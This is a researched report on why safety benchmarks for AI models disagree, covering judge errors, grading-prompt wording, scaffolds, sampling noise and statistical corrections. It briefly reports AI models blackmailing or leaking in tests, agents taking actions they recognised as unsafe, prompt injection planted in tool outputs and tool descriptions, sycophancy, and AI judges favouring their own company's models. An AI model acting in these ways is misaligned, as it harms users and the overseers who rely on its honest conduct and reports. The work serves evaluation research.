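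Capability does not fully explain the differences in safety scores, however. Wang and colleagues compared how models with similar knowledge scores did on the test of blackmail and leaking. o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 0.19, where 1 is safest. Differences in training are a plausible reason, but the study could not test this.

The direction of the link between models' knowledge and their behavior on this test is also unclear. Among the first 21 models, more knowledgeable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was 0.07 among the 19 new models and −0.16 across all 40. MMLU and GPQA measure what models know rather than how well they plan or use tools, so adjusting for them removes only part of any effect of capability.

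### Different dangers and different roles

Benchmarks can also rank models differently because the models have different strengths. Refusing a user who asks for help with fraud requires a model to recognise a harmful request. Resisting a planted instruction requires it to work out who is entitled to give it instructions, even when the planted one looks harmless. A model trained to do one of these may not learn to do the other.

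R-Judge also tests models in a different role, asking them to assess another agent's behaviour. Among Wang and colleagues' 18 models, DeepSeek-V3 had the best balanced accuracy on R-Judge but only the eighth-best AgentHarm score. Li and colleagues note that agents in several benchmarks have recognised that an action is unsafe and taken it anyway. R-Judge might be a reasonable way to choose a model to monitor other agents, but it is a poor guide to how the model will act when it has tools of its own.

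Comparisons between benchmarks cannot cleanly separate these causes, because the tasks, tools and scorers change together. Sakib and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only where the attack appeared. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool is for. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the check for success the same.

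The two rankings ordered 35 of the 78 pairs of models differently. Unrelated rankings would differ on about half, or 39, so these two had little in common. Kendall's tau between them was about 0.10.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded in tool outputs | Attacks that succeeded in tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

These weaknesses were fairly consistent across different kinds of work. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to predict which of the two places would be more dangerous in the fourth group. They were right in 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The reversals are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, although the study covered only one main type of malicious message.

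The result also shows that two benchmarks for "prompt injection" may disagree because the category is broad enough for them to exploit different weaknesses. The result does not explain why AgentDojo and InjecAgent conflict in Li and colleagues' table, because both put the attack in tool outputs.

Li and colleagues suggest that a test's realism also matters. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools on isolated computers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks that could go wrong. ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools, found failures in 24% of cases even for the safest agent. These studies used different tasks and models, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. Greater realism would also change a ranking only if it affected some models' failure rates more than others'.

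The best-supported of these explanations is that the benchmarks test for dangers that really differ. Sakib and colleagues demonstrated large reversals under controlled conditions, and AgentHarm's results were closest to those of the other test of harmful compliance. Floor effects explain why InjecAgent can't usefully rank newer models, and small panels explain at least one trade-off that later disappeared. Capability clearly distorts some scores, but models with similar knowledge still behave very differently.

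A buyer's choice of benchmark should therefore depend on how the agent will be used. If the agent will read emails and web pages from strangers but use only trusted tools, the results for tool outputs matter most, and Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-4.1 on those. If it will install tools written by third parties, the results for tool descriptions matter too, and GPT-4.1 did far better on those.

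## How the judge and the scoring rule reorder the same responses

Testers can see how much of a ranking depends on the scoring alone by regrading saved responses with a different judge, grading prompt or formula for combining the verdicts.

### When scoring errors reverse two models

Suppose a scorer catches a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If a model's true harmful-response rate is p, the scorer flags tp responses that are harmful and f(1 − p) that are not. Adding them gives

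measured rate = f + (t − f)p

If a scorer flags the same share t of harmful responses and the same share f of harmless ones for every model, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by t − f. On average, even a poor scorer therefore puts the models in the right order whenever t is greater than f. For example, a scorer that flags 60% of harmful responses and 40% of harmless ones turns true harmful-response rates of 10% and 15% into measured rates of 42% and 43%.

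But the smaller gap is much harder to detect. A tester would need about 56 times as many responses to tell these two models apart as reliably as with a perfect scorer.

Scoring more responses doesn't help when the scorer's errors differ between models. In this invented example, the scorer misses half of Model B's harmful responses, perhaps because B surrounds them with disclaimers that look like refusals.

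| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate | 10% | 15% |
| Harmful responses caught (t) | 90% | 50% |
| Harmless responses flagged (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 9.2% |

B is the more harmful model but has the lower measured rate. Reversing the order through t takes a large difference, with the scorer catching less than about 61% of B's harmful responses. A much smaller difference in f is enough. If the scorer catches 90% of both models' harmful responses, A's measured rate exceeds B's once the scorer flags about 7% of A's harmless responses instead of 2%. Most responses are harmless, so a small change in f affects many of them.

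A smaller drop in t is enough to reverse the order when the true rates are closer. If B's true rate were 11%, the order would reverse once t for B fell from 90% to below 82%.

### Correcting the measured rates

An analyst who knows t and f can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimating the judge's error rates from a sample of responses that people have also labelled. In the example above, the correction recovers 10% for A and 15% for B.

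It works there because each model has its own t. Human labels are expensive, and estimating t and f once for all models would require fewer of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the estimates can be reused this way if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, not on which model wrote it.

If that condition fails, a shared correction can't restore the order, because it subtracts the same number from both measured rates and then divides both by the same number. With t set to the average of 70%, the corrected rates in the example are 12.9% for A and 10.6% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 1.6 points to about 2.4.

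Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a failure in real data. Two judges graded answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, t − f for one judge was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so its verdicts on Gemma were hardly better than guesses. Applying the same correction to both models in that subject produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The tests measured accuracy rather than safety, but they show that a judge's errors can depend heavily on which model it is grading.

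Separate corrections need a lot of labelling. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each model in the invented example. Under the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the corrected gap of 5 points would still have a margin of error of more than 6 points, even with unlimited test prompts.

### How accurate safety judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety judges. It compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels of responses from four openly downloadable models, mostly to prompts designed to get around the models' refusals. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

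Accuracy also depended on the model being judged. On plain harmful requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. When half the responses are harmful, t − f equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so it was 0.16 for Gemma and −0.10 for Llama, which means the judge flagged Llama's harmless responses more often than its harmful ones. Some combinations of model and prompt type had as few as 105 labelled responses, so chance may explain part of the difference.

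These figures probably understate how well the judges do on a whole benchmark. People labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge would grade correctly. According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The percentages printed beside these counts are the wrong way round.)

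Combining the judges did not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but disagreed with the human labels. Judges may all make the same mistakes about the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "harmful" rather than mistakes. The human labellers judged whether a model was trying to comply, so they could label a response harmful even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable information would label the same response harmless.

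### Strictness without error

Scorers can also disagree because they set different thresholds for harm. The labellers graded each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted grades of 3 or more as harmful. Grade 3 covers partial compliance, with caveats or incomplete instructions. A stricter scorer might also count grade 2, and a more lenient one only grades 4 and 5.

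In the invented results below, every scorer agrees on every grade. Model A often gives partial answers. Model B refuses more often, but when it complies, it usually complies fully.

| Grades counted as harmful | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 30% | 18% |
| 3 to 5 | 20% | 12% |
| 4 and 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 only | 2% | 6% |

B looks safer under the two stricter definitions and A under the two more lenient ones. Two models keep the same order at every threshold only if one of them never has the higher rate in such a table.

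This is dominance again, with each threshold as a criterion. Averaging the grades still involves a choice about thresholds, because the average grade is 1 plus the sum of the four rates, which weights each threshold equally. Here the average is 1.57 for A and 1.46 for B, so B ranks first.

A scorer that is stricter or more lenient than the analyst can appear to make more errors on one model than on another. If the analyst counts grades of 3 or more as harmful, a scorer that flags only grades 4 and 5 appears to catch 25% of A's harmful responses and 83% of B's. An analyst should therefore check that the scorer uses the same definition of harm before concluding that it is biased towards one model.

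Strictness alone does not explain Schwinn and colleagues' results. They varied the threshold of one judge, JailJudge, on Llama's responses and measured how often it scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one. It did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so no threshold can make these scores reliable.

### Judges that grade their own company's models

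A judge may be lenient towards responses that resemble its own. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested this with four models that answered the same 50 medical conversations, each missing the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer would acknowledge the gap or ask about it. The four models then graded all 200 answers. The table gives the share that each judge rated overconfident.

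| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 22% | 33% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 28% | 44% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 ranks second when it is the judge and last when Gemini is. Switching the judge from GPT-5.5 to Gemini raises GPT-5.5's rate by 22 points but leaves Gemini's unchanged. A generally stricter judge would normally raise both.

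After adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall, Afrasyab still found that judges favoured their own company's model (p = 0.04). The estimated advantage for GPT-5.5 was about 10 points, but that figure on its own could be due to chance. The study included only one model from each company, so it can't show whether a judge favours its company's models in general or just a familiar style.

Using several judges made this ranking more stable. With all four, the order from safest to least safe was Opus, Grok, GPT-5.5, Gemini, and it stayed the same when Afrasyab left out any one judge. But this stability doesn't show that the order is correct. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the answers and agreed with each other on only 74% of them. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. The clinicians graded only about a dozen answers per model, too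 few to settle the order of GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

The effect of self-grading was smaller in *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark that combines text and images. Three of its 12 models belonged to the same family as one of the two judges. Grading them with only the other judge moved each by at most two places in the ranking. On one part of the benchmark, the average attack success rate was 33.1% with one judge and 24.0% with the other. But the most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four rules for combining the judges' assessments.

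### Rewording the judge's instructions

Even with a single judge, the wording of the grading prompt can change the scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with twelve different prompts. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim or one overall verdict, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all the prompts defined harm as specific, usable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

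| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek's rate varied by 24.2 points, although its responses never changed. Most of the variation came from differences in wording that don't seem to change the meaning. The average model's rate varied by 13.4 points across all twelve judge prompts and by up to 10.8 points among prompts that differed only in wording. For example, rates were much higher when the prompt called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

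The ranking changed far less between prompts than the rates did. The average Kendall's tau between two prompts was 0.89, so on average less than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. In the published rates, only two pairs ever reverse. Sonnet ranks below GLM-5 under two prompts and above Kimi under one, and the gap is less than 2 points each time. DeepSeek always has the highest rate, and no model has a lower rate than MiniMax under any prompt. A stricter prompt tends to raise most models' rates together, so the models most likely to change order are those whose rates are already close.

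Xinran Zhang also reports much higher reversal figures, including 84% for GLM-5 and Sonnet. This is the share of resampled sets of requests in which at least two of the twelve prompts give different orders for the two models. That can easily happen when two models are nearly tied, so the figure does not mean that 84% of comparisons between prompts would reverse their order.

The large swings matter more when testers grade different models with different prompts. DeepSeek's lowest rate, 13.3%, is below Kimi's highest, 17.7%, even though Kimi has the lower rate under all twelve prompts. A developer that chose its own grading prompt could therefore make its model appear safer than a model that does better when both are graded with the same prompt.

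Most of the variation comes from the copyright requests. The rate for these 100 requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, enough to move the rate for the whole benchmark by about 10 points. The other six categories together could move it by less than 3. People may reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so much of the variation may reflect an unclear definition rather than careless grading.

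In a second experiment, Xinran Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. Each judge used different prompts, so the effects of judge and wording are hard to separate. GLM-5 flagged responses at the highest rate, 14.2% compared with 7.9% for Sonnet, but it had the four strictest wordings. On those same four prompts in the first experiment, Sonnet flagged an average of about 17%, so Sonnet was the stricter of the two.

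There are no human labels to check which prompt was most accurate. Sonnet was also one of the six models it graded, and both pairs that reversed include it. It may have favoured its own responses, which would have affected its position in the ranking. The second experiment does not rule this out, because all three of its judges were also among the models being ranked.

### Why other scores barely move

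Changing the judge had much less effect on *EmbodiSafety*, the benchmark for AI systems that control physical devices. None of the five rescored models' scores changed by more than 1.5 points under either new judge. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the order of all five models on both parts of the benchmark, but Gemini 3.7 Flash reordered three models on the part that uses single images. Higher scores in the table are better.

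| Model | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 50.3% | 49.1% | 51.6% |

EmbodiSafety-4B, which the benchmark's designers trained, ranks first of these three under the judge the designers chose and last under Gemini. The three scores are within 2 points of each other in every column, so none of these rankings is good evidence of which model is safest.

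The benchmark's design helps explain its stability. A model must first choose the right type of response, such as refusing or asking a question, and a fixed rule checks that choice against a reference answer. The judge grades only the responses that pass. It receives the reference answer and checks specific points, such as whether the response identifies the hazard. This leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether a free-form answer is harmful.

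The judges were also more accurate. Two experts graded 300 of the responses to single images, and GPT-5 agreed with their consensus on 93.7%. It passed about 92% of the responses that the experts passed and 4.5% of those they failed, so t − f was about 0.87. In Schwinn and colleagues' balanced sample, t − f was only about 0.1. Their cases were harder, but also closer to what judges grade in tests of harmful requests.

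The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since *EmbodiSafety* varied the judge and kept the prompt fixed, while Xinran Zhang's main experiment did the reverse. Scorers that apply very different tests can disagree far more than either set of results suggests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one of eight attack categories had the highest success rate under one scorer and the lowest under another.

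### Turning the same verdicts into a different score

The same verdicts can produce different rankings, depending on the formula the tester uses to combine them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked medical AI systems by which answers clinicians preferred, then ranked them again with that preference overridden for answers the clinicians had flagged as unsafe or inaccurate, and the order changed. However, the models had answered different mixes of tasks, so neither ranking reliably shows which model is safest.

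R-Judge, the benchmark in which models label records of other agents' behaviour, provides a clearer example. Its official score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that labels everything unsafe has perfect recall. Its precision is q, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the 571 records were unsafe, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

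F1 can also put real models in a misleading order. The scores for Llama 3.1 70B and the recall figures below are calculated from Wang and colleagues' published results.

| Model | Unsafe records labelled correctly | Safe records labelled correctly | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 11% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Llama has the higher F1 because it labels nearly everything unsafe. o3-mini scores far higher on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the first two columns. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

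F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe records. If only 30% were unsafe and both models kept the same error rates, o3-mini would have an F1 of about 0.68 and Llama about 0.49, which would reverse their order. Balanced accuracy would not change, because it equals (1 + t − f)/2, where t is the share of unsafe records caught and f is the share of safe ones wrongly flagged. Ranking models by balanced accuracy therefore ranks them by t − f, which also determines how well a scorer preserves the gaps between the models it grades.

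A buyer choosing a model to monitor other agents may still prefer Llama's pattern of errors if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. F1 is a poor guide to that choice because the weight it gives each error changes with the share of unsafe records.

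## How test settings and small samples change the order

Test settings and the choice of prompts can both change a ranking before any scoring takes place, but they need different remedies. A reversal caused by a setting will recur whenever someone uses that setting, so the tester has to decide which setting is closest to real use. If two models switch places because of which prompts happened to be chosen, a larger sample of prompts will probably restore the order.

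### Three small models under 48 settings

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran three openly downloadable models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks. They varied four things:

- the prompt template, with a minimal version, one that gives the model a role, one with detailed instructions and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning
- the number of worked examples (0, 3 or 5)
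- the sampling temperature (0, 0.3 or 0.7)
- the way of reading the answer, either by extracting it from the model's text or by comparing how likely the model finds each listed answer

Comparing likelihoods involves no sampling, so there are 48 combinations rather than 72. CrowS-Pairs allows only the likelihood method and has 12.

The flip rate of two models is the share of settings that go against the majority order. If A scores higher under N₊ settings and B under N₋, out of N settings in total, then

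flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / N

The rate cannot exceed one half, because the smaller of two groups cannot contain more than half of the settings. A rate of 0 means the order never reverses.

For each benchmark, the table gives the highest flip rate of any pair of models and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occur. The last two columns leave out the two least standard choices, the step-by-step template and a temperature of 0.7.

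| Benchmark | Subject | Highest flip rate | Orders | Highest flip rate, standard settings | Orders, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | Needless refusal | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | 3 | 0.000 | 2 |

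On TruthfulQA, 0.479 means that 23 of the 48 settings ranked these two models in the opposite order from the majority. If none of the other 25 produced a tie, two settings picked at random would give opposite orders 51% of the time, so the order under one setting would not help predict the order under another.

On XSTest, a tester could produce any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the settings, though one of those orders appears only at a temperature of 0.7. Leaving out unusual settings raises the highest flip rate on both ToxiGen and XSTest, so those settings don't explain most of the reversals.

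How often pairs reverse on TruthfulQA depends heavily on how the answer is read. No pair reverses under the 12 settings that use likelihoods, while the flip rate reaches 0.361 when the software extracts answers from text. On ToxiGen, however, likelihoods give a flip rate of 0.417, which is higher than the 0.361 for extracted answers.

Changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of two models even if the test works perfectly. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, Model A has a 30% chance of complying with any harmful prompt, while Model B always complies with 10% of the prompts and always refuses the rest. B ranks as safer. At 0, where each model takes its most probable option, A refuses everything and B still complies with 10%, so A ranks as safer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change what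 the test measures.

The software package that runs the test can matter as much as any of these choices. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran Qwen on TruthfulQA in three common packages with nominally identical settings and got scores of 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. On BBQ, two of the packages gave 68.3% and 91.0%. But the packages were scoring different things. For example, one compared the likelihoods of the full answers, while another compared those of the letters A to D. The packages may also have sampled different questions. A table that takes each model's score from a different package could therefore get the order wrong even for models that are 20 points apart.

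### How far these results reach

The three models are small, and the researchers ran them in a compressed 4-bit form. Compression probably isn't the main cause of the reversals, since a smaller check at 16 bits gave the same order in 17 of 18 cases. None of the five benchmarks tests jailbreaks or agents.

The researchers also picked the settings by hand, and adding more settings that favour one model would change the flip rate, so the rate is not the probability that two laboratories will disagree. Some of the settings probably broke the test. On both ToxiGen and XSTest, all three models have the same lowest score, 50.5%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question.

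The flip rate counts every lead, however small. Averaged over the settings, Qwen scores 69.4% on BBQ and Yi 68.1%, and the test has only 292 questions. When two models are this close, a setting that changes a few answers can reverse their order, and the reversal might not recur with different questions.

On some benchmarks, larger models' scores varied less across settings. Across four of the settings, XSTest scores varied by 35 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and by 7 points for a 32-billion-parameter version. Yi's scores varied by 14 points for the 9-billion version and by 2 points for the 34-billion version. On TruthfulQA, the larger versions varied more than the small ones, and Qwen's range grew from 49 points to 63.

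### Evidence from larger models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six of the leading models as of February 2026. The main setting it varied was the scaffold, the software around a model that controls what the model sees. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps with simple tools. The critic scaffold has a second copy of the model review the answer. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results.

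The clearest reversal came on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The table shows how often each of five models resisted the user's view on about 500 opinion questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
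| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

ReAct and the critic leave the order of all five models unchanged. Opus falls from first place to third under map-reduce, and GPT-5.2 moves into first.

One possible reason is that Opus often copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the smaller questions. It did so for half of the questions and resisted the user's view on only 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. This can be only part of the explanation, because DeepSeek copied such details even more often and lost just 4 points.

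Map-reduce also hides the answer options from most of the calls that process the parts. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 91% of Opus's loss but only 40% of GPT-5.2's. The same software change therefore affects models by very different amounts, which is necessary for their ranks to reverse.

Two models also switched order when the answer format changed. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% when the questions were multiple-choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models wrote their own answers. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge scored the written ones, so the scorer changed along with the format.

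Gringras's benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, so the results may not carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, which could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect.

A model's rank can depend on the service through which testers access it. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a test of harmful requests in four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 share first place with perfect scores of 1.00, only because the service's moderation blocked every prompt before it reached the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes next with 0.89. The perfect scores are relevant to a customer who will use the same service, but they do not measure how the two models would respond without the filter.

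### How often chance reverses two models

Suppose that Model A would give harmful responses to 10% of all the prompts a tester might have chosen, and Model B to 15%. If the tester draws n prompts separately for each model, the measured gap will vary around 5 points with a standard error of

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / n]

With 50 prompts per model, the standard error is 6.6 points, which is larger than the gap. The normal approximation gives the chance that B, the worse model, looks better.

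| Prompts per model | Standard error of the gap | Chance that B looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 22% |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 14% |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 6% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 1.6% |

The approximation does not restrict the number of harmful responses to whole numbers. In an exact calculation for 50 prompts, B produces fewer harmful responses than A 18% of the time and the same number 9% of the time.

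Ranking two models reliably takes far larger samples when their true rates are closer. If A's true rate is 10% and B's is 11%, B looks better 32% of the time with 400 prompts, and the tester would need about 5,100 prompts to bring that below 5%.

Some of this noise arises because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at a temperature of 0, it changed between seeds on 5% to 12% of them, partly because of tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

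Most of these changes cancel out when the tester calculates a rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 94% of the responses to a prompt received the same verdict. This implies that a single run's refusal rate would typically be within 1 point of its long-run average. An error of that size could reverse the order of Llama (79.3% refused) and Gemma 3 12B (78.5%), but it would not bring either close to Qwen 3 8B (92.5%).

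Repeating the same prompts reduces only the noise from varying responses. For Llama, that noise accounts for at most about a third of the variance, and the rest comes from the tester's choice of prompts. New prompts reduce both kinds of noise, so 800 prompts used once give a more precise score than 400 used twice.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them without requiring more prompts. If a sample happens to contain many difficult prompts, both models will score worse, and much of that effect will cancel out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

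Suppose that A and B respond to the same 400 prompts with these results.

| | B harmful | B harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **A harmful** | 30 | 10 |
| **A harmless** | 30 | 330 |

The rates are still 10% and 15%. But the 360 prompts on which the models agree contribute nothing to the gap, which depends only on the 10 prompts where A alone failed and the 30 where B alone did. If b and c are these two numbers, the standard error is

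√[b + c − (c − b)²/n] / n

This comes to 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 for separate samples. To get the same precision from separate samples, the tester would need about 890 prompts for each model.

A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap needs about 680 prompts per model if each model gets different prompts, but about 310 if both get the same ones, according to Miller's sample-size formula. The reduction is larger when the models tend to fail on the same prompts, and it disappears if their failures are unrelated.

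These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many safety benchmarks put the same request into several jailbreak templates. If a tester makes 400 prompts from 40 requests, and a model tends to refuse or accept a request whatever the template, the test may give little more information than one with 40 prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

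Comparing many models also makes false differences more likely. Twelve equally safe models form 66 pairs, and a test with a 5% error rate would find a false difference in about three of them. Holm's correction requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. With 66 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/66, the next below 0.05/65, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies this correction to every pair, including those the tester does not plan to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which of two models ranks higher need both pairing and a correction of this kind.

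### Resampling the prompts

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, estimates the uncertainty in a whole ranking without a formula. For a test of 400 prompts, the analyst draws 400 at random from the test, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on the new set. After a thousand draws, the share in which two models change places shows how much their order depends on which prompts the test happens to include. The analyst must include every model's results for each prompt drawn, and must draw related prompts as a group.

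Resampling can't reveal an error that affects every prompt, such as an unsuitable template or a biased scorer, because every resampled set contains the same error. It also reuses the same responses. The spread of verdicts across prompts reflects some of the randomness in those responses, but the analyst can't tell how much without running the models again. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang resampled requests that each had only one response, and warns that new responses could change the estimated reversal rates.

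The analyst also has to decide what to resample. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues studied 37 older models on the general-purpose HELM benchmark in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023). When they resampled individual questions, neighbouring models often changed places even with the full set. Models two places apart did so less than 5% of the time with only a quarter of the questions. The ranking was much less stable when they resampled the 16 tasks instead. An interval based only on resampling questions therefore leaves out uncertainty about whether other equally suitable tasks would give the same order.

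### Rank intervals

A numbered list gives every model its own place, even when the data can't separate them. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's place. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

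The same method works for harmful-response rates if lower counts as better. In this invented example, each model responded to 400 prompts.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7.1% to 12.9% | 1 to 3 |
| B | 15% | 11.5% to 18.5% | 1 to 3 |
| C | 16% | 12.4% to 19.6% | 1 to 3 |
| D | 30% | 25.5% to 34.5% | 4 |

D is clearly last, and the ranges show that B's place above C is uncertain. But they understate the evidence that A and B differ. Those two are 5 points apart with a margin of error of 4.6, so a direct comparison shows a difference even though their intervals overlap. Testing both on the same prompts would make the difference clearer.

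Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges of possible ranks overlap, which can hide a clear difference. Suppose the first of three models has a score interval entirely above the third's, while the second's interval overlaps both. The first model could then rank 1 or 2 and the third could rank 2 or 3, so Arena treats them as tied even though the data separate them. Rank ranges are useful for reading a long list, but a buyer choosing between two models should look at the interval for the difference between their scores.

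### Telling a setting from chance

If two models change places between two settings, a tester can investigate the cause as follows.

1. Run both models under both settings on the same prompts, with the same scorer, and run each setting at least twice. If the order changes between runs with identical settings, the settings are not needed to explain the reversal.
2. Calculate the gap under each setting, with an interval based on the differences between the models on each prompt.
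3. Calculate how much the gap changed between settings, again prompt by prompt, with its own interval.
4. Correct for the number of pairs and settings examined, or repeat the comparison on new prompts.

If the interval for the change in the gap between the two models includes zero, chance could explain the change. If it excludes zero, the setting affected the two models differently. To establish a true reversal, the tester also needs to show that the gap is clearly different from zero under each setting and that the two gaps have opposite signs.

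Gringras's two reversals show why the last condition matters. The margins below are calculated from the published rates as if all the samples were independent, so they are probably too wide. The margins for the answer formats are based on 70 questions, each counted once, although each model answered every question twice in each format.

| Settings compared | Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, first setting | Opus's lead, second setting | Change |
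|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, then map-reduce | 6.5 ± 6.2 | −13.6 ± 6.0 | 20.1 ± 8.7 |
| Written answers, then multiple choice | 15.0 ± 15.3 | −15.0 ± 16.4 | 30.0 ± 22.4 |

Map-reduce clearly hurt Opus relative to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead with that method. Opus's lead with direct prompting is less certain, because it only just exceeds its margin of error and would not remain significant after Holm's correction across the ten pairs of models.

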